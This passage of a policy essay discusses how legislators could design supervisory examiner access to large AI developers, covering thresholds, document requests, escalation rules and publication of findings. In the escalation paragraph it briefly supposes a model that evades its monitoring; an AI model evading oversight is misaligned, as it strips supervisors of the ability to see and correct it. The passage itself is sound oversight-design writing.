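Legislators drafting a law on supervisory access would first have to decide which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of covering large developers suits supervision by a dedicated team. Legislators could borrow California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York uses the same ones, according to PolicyRisk, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same revenue figure for Illinois's audits. But these thresholds might eventually cover too many companies for close supervision. Supervising 12 developers with 15 to 20 examiners each would take 180 to 240 examiners. The agency might then have to reserve full teams for the companies with the most capable models and examine the rest once a year.

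Seeing more of a developer's papers would make examiners' access more useful but also more intrusive. A short list could cover risk assessments, decision memos, incident logs, internal audit reports, and anything the directors received about safety. Examiners would seldom need customers' private conversations or the details of training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But if the list were fixed, companies would know which documents to keep bad news out of. Legislators could let examiners request other documents by giving a written reason connected to catastrophic risk. That condition would also limit what Wills calls mission creep, in which a supervisor gradually takes on problems that other regulators handle better.

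Escalation needs rules because officials left to their own discretion can act arbitrarily or delay. The law could specify events that require a formal decision, such as a false statement to the board, a missed deadline for fixing a serious problem, or a model that evades its monitoring, but let officials choose the response. The company would receive written reasons and could appeal, though an urgent order might stay in force during the appeal.

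Deciding what to publish may be hardest. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models and settled for confidential summaries. California will instead publish anonymous, combined figures about incidents. But with only five developers, readers might easily guess which company a figure refers to, so a cautious agency might publish almost nothing.

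The supervisor could at least report how many examinations it completed, how many serious findings it made, and how many companies missed deadlines. It could publish fuller accounts after a delay of perhaps two years, once most technical secrets had lost their value. After a disaster, the public would have a strong claim to see the supervisor's own file much sooner. The Federal Reserve released many of its confidential documents about Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the bank's failure.
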